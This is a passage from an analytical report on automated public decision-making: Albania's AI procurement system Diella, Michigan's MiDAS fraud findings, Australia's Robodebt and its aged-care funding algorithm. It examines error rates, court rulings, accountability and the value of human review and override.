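In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril argues that a system like Diella could make corruption easier. Officials and companies take a risk when they collude over a tender, because each needs the other's silence and an outsider may ask why an overpriced bid won. If nobody can inspect the program that chose the winner, they can attribute the result to it. Someone could alter its code, or train it on data chosen to favour certain bidders, "without leaving a trace". He does not claim that anyone has done this. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member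 of parliament, also told reporters that the technology may become a black box that centralises power if the institutions behind it lack integrity, according to Digi24.

The phrase "without leaving a trace" is too strong for some systems. With a published formula like the one for the laptops, any losing company can recalculate the points and show any error. Even if the code is secret, an outside auditor who keeps dated copies can see when somebody changed it. The auditor could also swap the companies' names on old bids and score them again, since the names should not affect the marks. Biased training data are harder to detect. A model might favour a company without using its name, for example by giving extra marks for a type of project that only this company has carried out.

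So the argument does not show that automation makes corruption worse. But having fewer people to watch helps only if their watchers don't answer to the same bosses. In Albania, the agency that developed and runs Diella also manages the state's databases and much of its other digital infrastructure, and the agency's leaders are under investigation. The government has not yet explained in detail how Diella will oversee tenders, so outsiders cannot tell who could change a result or who would notice.

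### Who answers for a wrong award?

The opposition asked whom the police should arrest if Diella helped somebody commit fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. El País reported that the government had never named a person as legally responsible for the system's decisions. Rama accepted some responsibility. Two presidential decrees of September 2025 put him in charge of setting up and running Diella, and he told parliament that this was part of his own duties, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. But a prime minister responsible for the whole project may not answer to a company that loses a contract through an error.

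Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It held that it could not review the decrees because they were addressed to one person, the prime minister, and so were not general rules. It also held that the members could not bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they had not shown that anyone had taken one of their powers. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* notes that the ruling did not confirm that Diella's appointment was constitutional.

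The court nevertheless discussed AI in government, and Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises its comments. The court described Diella as a platform that processes data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It said that technology cannot take over or transfer a power that the law gives to an official or public body, which always remains responsible for what it does with AI. It also said that public institutions must ensure human oversight and be able to suspend a system if somebody might have manipulated its data.

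Suspending the system counts as a halt in this report's sense. The published summaries do not say whether oversight must also include an override in individual cases. If no override is required, an official could be legally responsible for an award she had no power to change. She would be in the same position as the clerk at Ruth's benefits office, except that she could also be sued. The court did not need these remarks to reject the case, so it is uncertain how strictly later judges will apply them.

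Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought that the court should have decided the main question and that a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026).

### Gjoni and the return of manual checks

In November 2026 Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which will work alongside Diella on a range of procurement processes. He expects the two to give much greater control over tenders and eventually to persuade people that the right companies win. In remarks reported by Albeu, he said that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", the process will not be closed off on Diella's screen, and anyone with concerns will be able to follow it and check it manually. He expects losing companies to want to examine every page at first. He said the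 same month that he still dreamed of a procurement process carried out entirely by AI, though he called it complicated.

Manual checks would partly answer Kayser-Bril's objection, because a company that can see the bids, weights and marks can find an arithmetical mistake or a suspicious pattern. They would help less if a language model had graded the proposals, since the company could not tell from the marks why one proposal scored higher than another. A company that finds a mistake still needs a review body that can cancel the award and a safe way to complain.

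## Michigan and Robodebt: penalties issued before anyone checked

Some of the people whom Michigan penalised for unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015 say they found out about the penalties only when the state took their tax refunds. A program had sent them a questionnaire and, when they did not reply, recorded that they had cheated on purpose. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also demanded money from welfare recipients and left them to show that they did not owe it.

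Both systems applied fixed rules that officials had chosen, so neither needed machine learning. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that Michigan's software was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case brought by five former claimants.

### From a wage mismatch to a seized refund

Kristen Mendyk, one of the five, drew unemployment benefits from July 2011 to March 2012. She misreported her wages, which she says was a mistake, and an employer disputed her claim. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency sent her a questionnaire about possible fraud in 2012 and again in November 2013. She never answered, and says she no longer lived at the address the agency used.

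By the time of the second questionnaire, the agency was using a new program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared the wages employers had paid with what claimants had declared and sent a questionnaire when the two did not match. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic messages and 14 if they used paper. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS issued a *default finding*, a decision against someone for not responding. The finding was that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency, which is much more serious than having been overpaid.

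Claimants who answered the multiple-choice form could still be found to have committed fraud, because certain choices led to that finding even if they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information. The court noted that MiDAS had no programming to determine intent.

The agency recorded three findings of fraud against Mendyk between November 2013 and January 2014. An employee had opened the cases, but according to the log, the program decided and closed them within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In February 2014 the agency billed her for $32,748. Of this, $9,355 was for benefits she had allegedly received in error, and nearly all the rest was penalties, which could reach four times the overpayment. From May 2014 to July 2016 the agency took $5,984 from her tax refunds and wages, while the post office returned several of its letters as undeliverable.

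Some facts count against Mendyk. She was responsible for keeping her address up to date, and she says she learned of the findings in 2017, although she had listed the debt in a bankruptcy petition in December 2016. In April 2017 she signed a settlement in which she admitted the fraud and agreed to pay $6,794, but in her lawsuit she maintained that she had made an honest mistake. The agency had good reason to ask about her wages, but an unanswered letter was not good grounds for concluding that she had lied.

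### What silence proves

Ruling against people who don't respond can be reasonable. Someone who ignores a civil lawsuit normally loses it, because otherwise defendants could escape liability by not responding. A benefits agency has the same problem with people who don't reply. But a court usually requires evidence that the papers reached the defendant before it enters a default, and it can reopen the case if she had a good excuse. MiDAS's notices gave claimants 30 days to appeal but did not mention that the agency would accept a late appeal for good cause.

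In Schauer's terms, the rule was meant to target dishonesty and used a missed deadline to represent it, though the two have little to do with each other. MiDAS often sent questions about benefits that had ended a year or more earlier, so many of the people it contacted had moved house or stopped checking their accounts on the agency's website. A default that only required them to repay a documented overpayment would have been easier to defend than one that also multiplied the sum by five.

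The agency's own consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had warned it about some of these risks. CSG advised it to tell claimants on the form that the inquiry concerned fraud and to state how much money was at stake. The new form did neither, and also dropped an earlier warning that failure to respond would lead to a finding of fraud. CSG had also proposed that MiDAS only recommend decisions. An examiner would review each recommendation, and a manager would have to approve any departure from it.

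The same consultants wanted to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought the penalty too harsh. Supporters of rigid rules have a point that if the legislature has set a fourfold penalty and clerks quietly spare the people they pity, the penalty depends on which clerk handles the case. But the staff's reluctance also protected people whose guilt nobody had established, and the agency removed it without adding another test of intent.

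### Did a human in the process help?

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. The first results, which caused an uproar, covered 22,427 of 53,633 findings. The state decided that 20,965 of those 22,427 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% error rate that people still quote comes from these results.

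The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the complete figures for fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It separates cases the computer resolved from those the computer started and then referred to an investigator. The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for some of the reversals.

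| Results announced | Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By December 2016 | Computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, partial | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, complete | Computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, complete | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If the final 40,195 findings include all of the first 22,427, the agency reversed only about three-quarters of the rest, so 85% is a fairer figure than 93% for the automated findings as a whole. Both figures are appalling, but they are percentages of the accusations and don't measure how many real frauds MiDAS missed.

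The error rate was almost 50% lower when an investigator was involved, but investigators may not have caused the difference. The agency did not refer cases to them at random, and the cases they received may have been stronger from the start. For example, investigators might have received more of the claimants who had sent back a form, while the program handled those who had not.

"Staff involvement" could also mean very little, because employees who made fraud findings could use the same decision trees as MiDAS. In the case of Michelle Davison, another of the five claimants, employees' names appear beside every step but one, yet they reached the result the program would have reached. The agency mailed her questionnaire to an address where she says she no longer lived, and when she did not answer, it found that she had committed fraud. She gave the agency her new address two months later,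 but it never sent the questionnaire again. She eventually won a late appeal.

The agency did not categorize cases consistently. In May 2017 it counted about 28,000 findings with some staff involvement, but in August it counted only 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, even though the total under review had grown. It probably reclassified thousands of cases that staff had handled lightly as automated. How much human involvement appears to have helped therefore depends partly on how the agency classified those cases.

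A reversal also doesn't always prove that the original finding was false. In 72% of the reversals reported in May, the agency had spread a claimant's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks. The federal Department of Labor had since disallowed this practice, so reviewers reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown. Some of those claimants may have hidden earnings. The agency said it was often difficult to get employers to provide the breakdowns. It had earlier expected claimants to rebut the same averages, though they had none of the agency's authority over employers.

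Those cases made up about a third of the staff-involved findings reviewed by May. In each, the outcome depended on who had to produce the payroll records. If the agency had never averaged wages, and the other reversals had stayed the same, it would have reversed about 13% of the staff-involved findings instead of 47.5%. Investigators may therefore have been reasonably good at avoiding other mistakes while still making the one their instructions required. Letting officials override individual cases does not help much if they have orders to trust the faulty calculation.

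MiDAS also appears to have had a data problem that no decision tree could have fixed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that documents obtained by the Detroit Free Press showed a major problem with importing data into the program, so it often accused people without all the information it needed.

So the figures cannot show how much an investigator improved a typical case, but they do show that review was worthwhile by the first section's formula. With 85% of findings wrong, reviewers could have cancelled every correct finding and still reduced the total number of errors by catching just 18% of the false ones. The bail judges' mistakes therefore do not justify leaving a system like this without human review.

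### How Robodebt turned wages into debts

Robodebt depended on averaging, which was a side issue in the publicity about MiDAS. Australia's main working-age benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers gave the tax office a total for the year or for the period of a job. Robodebt compared these totals with the earnings people had declared to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or other details, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

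Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits in the second half. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging attributes to her | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
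| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | No claim | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe A$5,850. Robodebt could add a 10% recovery fee, bringing the apparent debt to A$6,435. She had reported her income honestly and was entitled to every dollar she had received.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also err in the claimant's favour. Under the same invented rules, a casual worker on benefits all year who alternates between earning A$400 and nothing should lose A$150 every second fortnight, or an average of A$75 a fortnight. Averaging her earnings to A$200 would reduce that loss to A$50. But people with short jobs and changing hours are the ones who move on and off benefits, so the method was least reliable for the group the government applied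 it to.

Michigan made the same mistake on a smaller scale. The agency accused Khadija Cole, another of the five claimants, of receiving wages of exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014. From that it calculated an overpayment of $4,706 and added a penalty of four times that amount. Identical wages for 13 weeks are possible, but an official who saw them in the file of someone claiming to be short of work might have questioned them.

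### A rule that broke the law

Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff chose the most suspicious mismatches, about 20,000 a year, and often contacted employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, Centrelink was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week. In a 2021 judgment, Australia's Federal Court put the wrongly claimed debts at more than A$1.7 billion, affecting about 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

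Benefits law required evidence of what a person had earned in the relevant fortnights, which an average does not provide. In November 2019, the government conceded this in a case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken. The Federal Court declared the demand against her invalid, and the government stopped relying on averages alone. In 2020, it promised to refund everyone affected.

A supporter of rigid rules can correctly object that Robodebt failed to enforce the law, rather than enforcing it too strictly. Parliament's rule was clear enough, and a program that followed it would have raised far fewer debts. But for four years, income averaging was in practice the rule for anyone who received a letter, and they had no way of seeing that it differed from the statute.

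In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that officials in the social services department had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law, and that the government went ahead anyway. It also found that the scheme had removed much of the human investigation that used to happen after a mismatch was found and before a debt was issued, and had shifted that checking onto recipients. Many had to find payslips from years earlier, sometimes from employers who had gone out of business.

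Having staff make the decisions would not by itself have made Robodebt lawful. In its first phase, before full automation in 2016, staff also used averages when a recipient did not provide records. Automation let the government make the same mistake far more often, and removed the person most likely to notice that a particular debt made no sense.

Appeals can correct individual decisions without fixing the systematic fault behind them, as happened with Robodebt. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that average income could not prove a debt. The government accepted the results for those claimants and did not challenge the rulings in a higher court, but it kept sending letters to everyone else. The tribunal had no power to halt the scheme, and it did not publish decisions at that level, so later claimants could not cite them.

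The commission heard from the mothers of two young men, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, who killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts. It said it was confident that these were not the only such deaths. Suicide seldom has a single cause, and nobody can give a reliable total. But the commission thought it was foreseeable that the scheme would harm people in distress by accusing them of owing money and then making it hard to reach anyone who could explain the debt.

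It recommended a consistent legal framework for future automated decisions. Agencies would have to tell people in plain language when they used automation, give them a clear route to a review, and open the business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also called for a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions. That body did not yet exist when IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* covered the aftermath in 2024. The government has since introduced an aged-care system that is hard to reconcile with this advice.

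Publishing the rules would probably have done the most to stop Robodebt early, because anyone who has worked irregular hours can see what is wrong with the arithmetic in the table above if they get to see it.

### Who paid in Michigan

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910 for benefits received the previous winter, and he protested online before the deadline. The agency passed his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, with the protest still unresolved, the agency seized his tax refund. When it finally considered the information he had submitted, it concluded that he had been honest and eligible. It declared its findings void that September and later returned the money.

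By then he had sued for himself and others in the same position. The agency argued for years that the claimants had sued too late or could not sue for damages at all. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court voted four to three to reject the second argument. It held that people can seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. An ordinary benefits appeal was not an adequate remedy because the claimants were challenging the seizure of their property without a hearing, not just the amount of benefits due. The majority reasoned that a right with no remedy is only a hope, but two of the dissenters answered that creating a right to damages is the legislature's job, and that courts can order officials to stop violating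 rights without also making taxpayers pay.

Three months later the state settled for $20 million. The Court of Claims gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. Bridge Michigan reported that over 3,000 people would share the money. By then the agency had accepted that computer errors led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

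Many of the others had paid nothing, so they had no seizure to challenge. More were excluded because the state's Supreme Court had decided in 2019 that claimants had six months to act from the day they first lost property. The settlement therefore covered only people from whom the state first collected on or after 9 March 2015, according to The Michigan Star's *Michigan Court Approves $20 Million Unemployment Fraud Settlement* (2023). That was exactly six months before Bauserman sued, and well over a year after MiDAS began finding fraud. Mendyk, whose losses began in May 2014, was too early. Such a short limit is hard on people who do not yet know that the system taking their money exists. The judge congratulated the lawyers on "a 100 percent settlement or better" for those they could represent, MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reported.

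The five claimants in the federal case tried to hold individual companies and officials liable, but each blamed another. Fast Enterprises had configured nearly all of MiDAS but said it had followed the agency's instructions. CSG had recommended averaging and managed the project but said it had no power to set policy. The district court at first let the claims against both companies proceed because more than one party can contribute to an injury. It later dismissed some defendants, apparently including both companies, but kept two agency supervisors in the case.

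In June 2023 the supervisors won as well. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains that officials are personally liable only if they violated clearly established law, and that the remaining claimants had not shown this. The court stressed that the state had offered them several protections before it took away any benefits. That account matches the written procedures better than it matches what happened to Mendyk, whose letters were returned, but the court was ruling on the supervisors' personal liability, not on whether MiDAS was fair.

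So the state paid, rather than the people who designed or ran MiDAS. That may be reasonable, since the state has more money than its supervisors do, and officials who fear personal ruin may refuse to make any difficult decision. But liability that arrives nine years later gives an agency little reason to test a program before using it. Michigan's legislature acted more directly when it banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer has identified.

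### Who answered in Australia

The Australian government settled a first class action in 2020 for A$112 million, on top of the refunds and cancelled debts. The Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021, and the judge condemned the scheme as a shameful chapter in public administration. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence about what officials had known, and the claimants' lawyers went back to court. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The inquiry had made the claims worth several times more, which suggests that claimants who settle before they can see an agency's internal advice may settle for far too little.

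Efforts to hold individuals responsible moved more slowly. The Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate, IDM reported, saying that the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct and that a second investigation would not provide a remedy for victims. The NACC's independent inspector found that its head had committed "officer misconduct" by failing to remove himself completely from that decision, according to The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia's anti-corruption body fell*. The NACC had to appoint someone else to reconsider the decision.

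The new investigation heard 39 witnesses in private and produced a 445-page report in 2026. On Line Opinion's *Australia's anti-corruption commissions have gone too far* states that the investigation found two of the six people corrupt and that no prosecution followed. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the investigation for all but exonerating Scott Morrison, the minister who had championed the scheme and later became prime minister, and argues that public hearings would have tested the witnesses' accounts better. Both articles are by critics. In 2024, the government's public service commission had found that 12 current and former officials broke the code of conduct, but it could do little to those who had already left.

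The Royal Commission traced Robodebt to decisions by ministers and senior officials, and the software did roughly what they wanted. The scheme is therefore a poor example of automation leaving nobody to blame. But automation did remove the person a claimant could have confronted at the time. It took a royal commission to identify those responsible, and three more years to decide what to do about them.

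### What a refund cannot repair

Repayment with interest nearly undoes the harm of losing money that a person could manage without for a while. Michigan's review led to more than $20.8 million in refunds. But according to the agency's interim figures, it owed a refund in only 13% of the staff-involved cases it reversed, because it had often collected nothing. Most of those claimants were harmed by the accusation and by the months or years they spent expecting the state to take their wages.

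Compensation also comes too late to prevent what people do when they cannot pay, and it cannot help those who died during Robodebt. In Michigan, three of the five federal claimants filed for bankruptcy with debts that included the agency's demand. The agency sought $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties from Patti Jo Cahoo, and went to court to stop her bankruptcy from wiping out the debt. It later withdrew or revised many such findings, but that does not repair a credit record or make up for missed rent. In a State of Michigan (2023) statement, the attorney general acknowledged that the settlement "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced".

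### Waiting until somebody has decided

Much of this harm arose because the agencies imposed penalties before anyone checked them. If an agency must suspend a penalty when the claimant contests it, she keeps her money until a human reviewer or a judge has ruled. The rule can stay just as strict, and officials need no new discretion. Suspension would have prevented the seizure of Bauserman's refund, because he protested six months before the agency took it.

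The obvious objection is that cheats will contest everything in order to delay. Whether suspension is still worthwhile depends on how often contested findings prove wrong. Let *p* be that share, let *H* be the harm of a wrongful collection that a later refund does not repair, and let *L* be what the state loses by waiting to collect a debt that turns out to be real. Suspension then does more good than harm if

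p·H > (1−p)·L

In the year to September 2016, Michigan's judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. At that rate, suspension is worthwhile only if *H* is more than about 1.4 times *L*. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, judges upheld fraud in only 8% of appeals against MiDAS's fraud findings. With so few upheld, suspension would be worthwhile even if *H* were a tenth of *L*. People who appeal probably have better cases than those who do not, but this rule causes delay only when someone appeals.

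*L* is usually small, because the state can charge interest and take a tax refund next year instead of this one, but it grows with the queue of appeals. Michigan's backlog peaked at more than 26,000 appeals in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Suspending collection at least makes the agency bear the loss from that queue, and the agency can shorten it by hiring more staff or sending out fewer bad accusations. If collection goes ahead during the appeal, the claimant bears the loss from the delay and the agency has no reason to hurry.

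Suspension does not help someone who never hears of the penalty. Mendyk could not contest findings sent to her old address. To protect people like her, the agency would also have to treat a returned letter as no notice, and have someone confirm that a claimant had received the accusation before taking her wages. That would cost more and let some real debtors avoid collection by moving. A cheaper compromise would let the agency collect the overpayment when a claimant doesn't respond, but withhold the penalty until an official had found evidence of intent.

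An order to suspend collections doesn't stop wage deductions until the payroll office is told to stop them. In January 2017 a federal judge told Michigan to "suspend all collection activity" against thousands of people accused of fraud. Bridge Michigan found that three weeks later the agency was still taking a quarter of Jason Doss's pay from Ford. By then it had collected more than $14,000 from him.

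The agency then faced a similar complaint about pandemic benefits. Workers said it had ordered them to repay millions of dollars before it resolved their protests and appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). A judge paused certain collections during the case. The agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025) reports that in May 2025 he approved a $55 million settlement affecting more than 23,000 workers and told the agency to end the pause. Michigan had turned off automatic fraud findings almost ten years before the settlement, but the agency could still collect money before reviewing workers' objections.

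## Australia's aged-care algorithm: an override removed by law

Within a year of the Robodebt inquiry's report, the Australian government decided to stop assessors from changing a computer's result about how much home care an older person should get. Officials told a Senate hearing that the government made this decision while preparing the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The ban took effect on 1 November 2025, when the new Support at Home programme began. Assessors had been able to override the result in an early trial, so the ban was deliberate.

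Mistakes are harder to notice in Support at Home than in Robodebt, which demanded money from people and so gave them a bill to dispute. Someone who gets too little help from Support at Home simply receives less money than a clinician might have chosen.

### What the assessor enters and what comes back

An assessor interviews the older person face to face or by phone and enters the answers in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). For someone with complex needs, this can take three hours. The form includes 11 clinically validated tests of things such as mobility or memory, and the assessor uses whichever apply.

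Two algorithms then process the answers. One assigns the person a funding class, and the other assigns her a priority category, which affects how long she waits for the money. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so it resembles MiDAS and Robodebt more than machine learning.

The eight funding classes range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Moving up or down one class changes funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

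Assessors can also type notes in free-text boxes, but the algorithms do not use them. An assessor might write that a woman's husband lifts her out of bed every morning and is about to have surgery. Unless the answers to the structured questions also record this, it cannot raise her funding or shorten her wait. Officials from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, which runs the system, said that feeding the notes into the algorithm was not practical. They said the notes still help the assessor write a support plan, which sets out how the person will use the funding set by the algorithm.

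A second official, the assessment delegate, has to approve the result. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if she could not change it. Julia Atkinson of the department replied that the delegate checks whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly. Atkinson said the human decision is to run the algorithm and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. The law therefore names a human decision-maker, but in practice the funding decision is automated, because the delegate cannot change the funding class.

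Assessors can still override the tool in some cases. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include a staff notice about the November 2025 manual. Under the notice, assessors may depart from the tool's result to recommend end-of-life care, short-term restorative or transition care, or a permanent place in a care home. "The override function" was still in the software, but assessors were told not to use it to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4, which was the decision most people cared about.

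### How the override disappeared

The department began building prototypes in 2020. In 2022 it ran a small "living lab" trial, overseen by Flinders University, in which assessors practised on actors playing older people. Atkinson said the override was available then. A three-month national trial followed in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments.

The consultants Taylor Fry reviewed the data from the national trial in a report that is among the released papers. They judged whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. Their scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human. They advised that a system meant for funding should first run for a period without affecting anyone's funding, and urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone. They also found that assessors hardly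 used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. This weakness matters because critics now say the algorithm may underestimate the needs of people with dementia.

The department points out that it also had more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to adjust the funding algorithm. But officials admitted at a Senate hearing in June 2026 that they had consulted nobody on the final version, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, adds that the department never trialled the algorithm before the rollout, and that its early guidance had promised assessors an override. These accounts are compatible because the department ran a large trial of the questions but not of the formula that now turns the answers into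 money.

The legal basis for the ban on overrides is less clear than this section's heading suggests. Section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 requires delegates to choose the funding class by the criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe. If the prescribed method is the algorithm, the delegate has nothing left to decide. Parliament also amended the Act to clarify the legal authority for automating administrative processes, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged care legislation* (2025). But in March 2026 the opposition senator Paul Scarr objected, in *Senate Speech*, that the ban appeared in a user guide and that the rule itself did not mention overrides. Officials told Pocock that the legislation forbade overrides, and the Ombudsman later agreed that assessors have no authority to replace the algorithm's result.

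### The case for consistency

The government's main argument is that the old system treated similar people differently. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate that people with similar clinical needs often got "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. This is a serious concern, since the magistrates in Harris County showed how much can depend on who decides. An older woman with a strict assessor would never have learned that another assessor would have given her twice as much. When the budget is fixed, overgenerous decisions also make other people wait longer.

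Pugh's evidence was that assessors approved 20–25% of packages in 2024–25 at level four, the highest level of the old programme, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Inconsistent assessors could produce this variation, but so could differences in population. Older people may be sicker in the jurisdictions with higher shares. People with milder needs may not apply there, or may use a separate programme for basic help. Long waits may also leave people frailer by the time they are assessed.

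A rough calculation shows how much applicants' needs would have to differ between places to explain the gap. Suppose that assessors everywhere give the top level to 80% of people with severe needs and to 10% of everyone else. They would approve 22.5% of packages at the top level if about 18% of applicants had severe needs, and 60% if about 71% did. A fourfold difference is conceivable in a small territory where hardly anyone with mild needs applies, but it would be very surprising in a large state. The department's figures therefore suggest real inconsistency, but they don't show how much. They don't cover differences between individual assessors within the same place, whom Pugh also blamed.

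The department could use its existing records to test whether sicker applicants or human discretion explain the gap between jurisdictions. It could run the current algorithm on the 2024–25 assessments and compare the share of applicants it would have put in the higher classes in each jurisdiction. If one jurisdiction's share was still much higher than the rest, its applicants would probably be sicker. If the gap disappeared, human discretion would be the likelier cause. A better test would be to have two assessors separately interview the same few hundred people, because a generous assessor may also have filled in the form generously.

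Pugh also cited some A$4 billion that people had not spent under the old programme, which he took as a sign that assessors had approved more than people needed. Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* puts the unspent balance at A$4.2 billion, or around A$14,000 a person. Some of that was surely excess, but people also leave money unspent when no provider has staff to send. The aged-care minister, Sam Rae, himself blamed providers' limited capacity when critics attacked the government for underspending by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

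Making decisions consistent also does not determine how generous they should be. The change that took the decision from assessors also let the government set the cut-offs between the classes, and decisions could have been equally consistent whether they were more or less generous on average. Some senators suspect that the government chose less generous cut-offs to ration care, and the consistency of the decisions would not disprove this.

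### The variation that remains

The algorithm gives the same result for the same answers, but two assessors may enter different answers for the same person. Whether a man can shower safely alone is partly a judgement, which may depend on whether the assessor watches him get up from a chair or hears about it by phone. Officials said about 24% of assessments take place by phone. Pugh conceded that the tool is only as strong as the information entered into it.

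A more basic problem is how the formula was built. According to the Hindustan Times article, the best way to build one is to assess many people, see what care they then receive, and check which amounts lead to good results. No public evidence shows that the department did this. Instead, experts looked at assessments and estimated how much support each person would need. The article adds that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. Whether errors compound depends on how the tool combines the tests. When a formula adds up scores, independent errors partly cancel, but if one test decides whether the rest count, a single mistake in that test can move a person down several classes.

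Banning overrides may also lead assessors to record less honest answers. An assessor who thinks the result is too low can no longer override it and write down her reasons, but she can still go back and record that her client falls more often than he does. Nobody has shown that this happens much. If it does, assessors are still using discretion where supervisors cannot see it, and the department will be using false data to adjust its algorithm.

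### What the review figures show

People who disagree with a result can ask the department for an internal review. Liao reports that the department received 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. That is roughly ten times the earlier monthly rate. Publicity may explain part of the rise. The ban on overrides may also contribute, because clients have more reason to request a review when assessors can't correct a result on the spot.

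By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that another 102 had no legal standing. The success rate of reviews depends on which of these cases are counted.

| Cases counted | Number | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| All finalised requests | 606 | 22% |
| All except those withdrawn or without standing | 289 | 46% |
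| Only those affirmed or changed | 224 | 59% |

The last two rows differ because the four published categories add up to 541, leaving 65 finalised requests unexplained. If the department had affirmed all 65, the success rate among requests it decided would be 46%. If it had changed all of them, the rate would be 68%. A defender of the algorithm can truthfully say that about one request in five succeeds, but it is also true, as a critic could point out, that most people who get a ruling win.

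The share of reviews that changed the decision also seems to have risen. At an earlier hearing, officials said they had finalised 181 reviews and reached a different decision in 24, or 13%. If they counted the same way both times, they changed 108 of the next 425, or 25%. The first batch may have contained a higher share of requests that the department could deal with quickly.

These percentages don't measure the algorithm's error rate. People ask for a review when they think the result is wrong, so their cases should contain more errors than average. But if assessors worked at the same pace as the year before, the requests probably amount to less than 1% of the assessments in that period. Most people who didn't ask for a review may have been content, though some may not have known why they got their class or may have been too ill to argue. A successful review also may not show that the formula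 was wrong. If reviewers have to follow the same prescribed method as delegates, they can mainly correct the answers that went into it, so people whose answers were recorded accurately have little to gain from a review.

### Motor neurone disease and the missing exception

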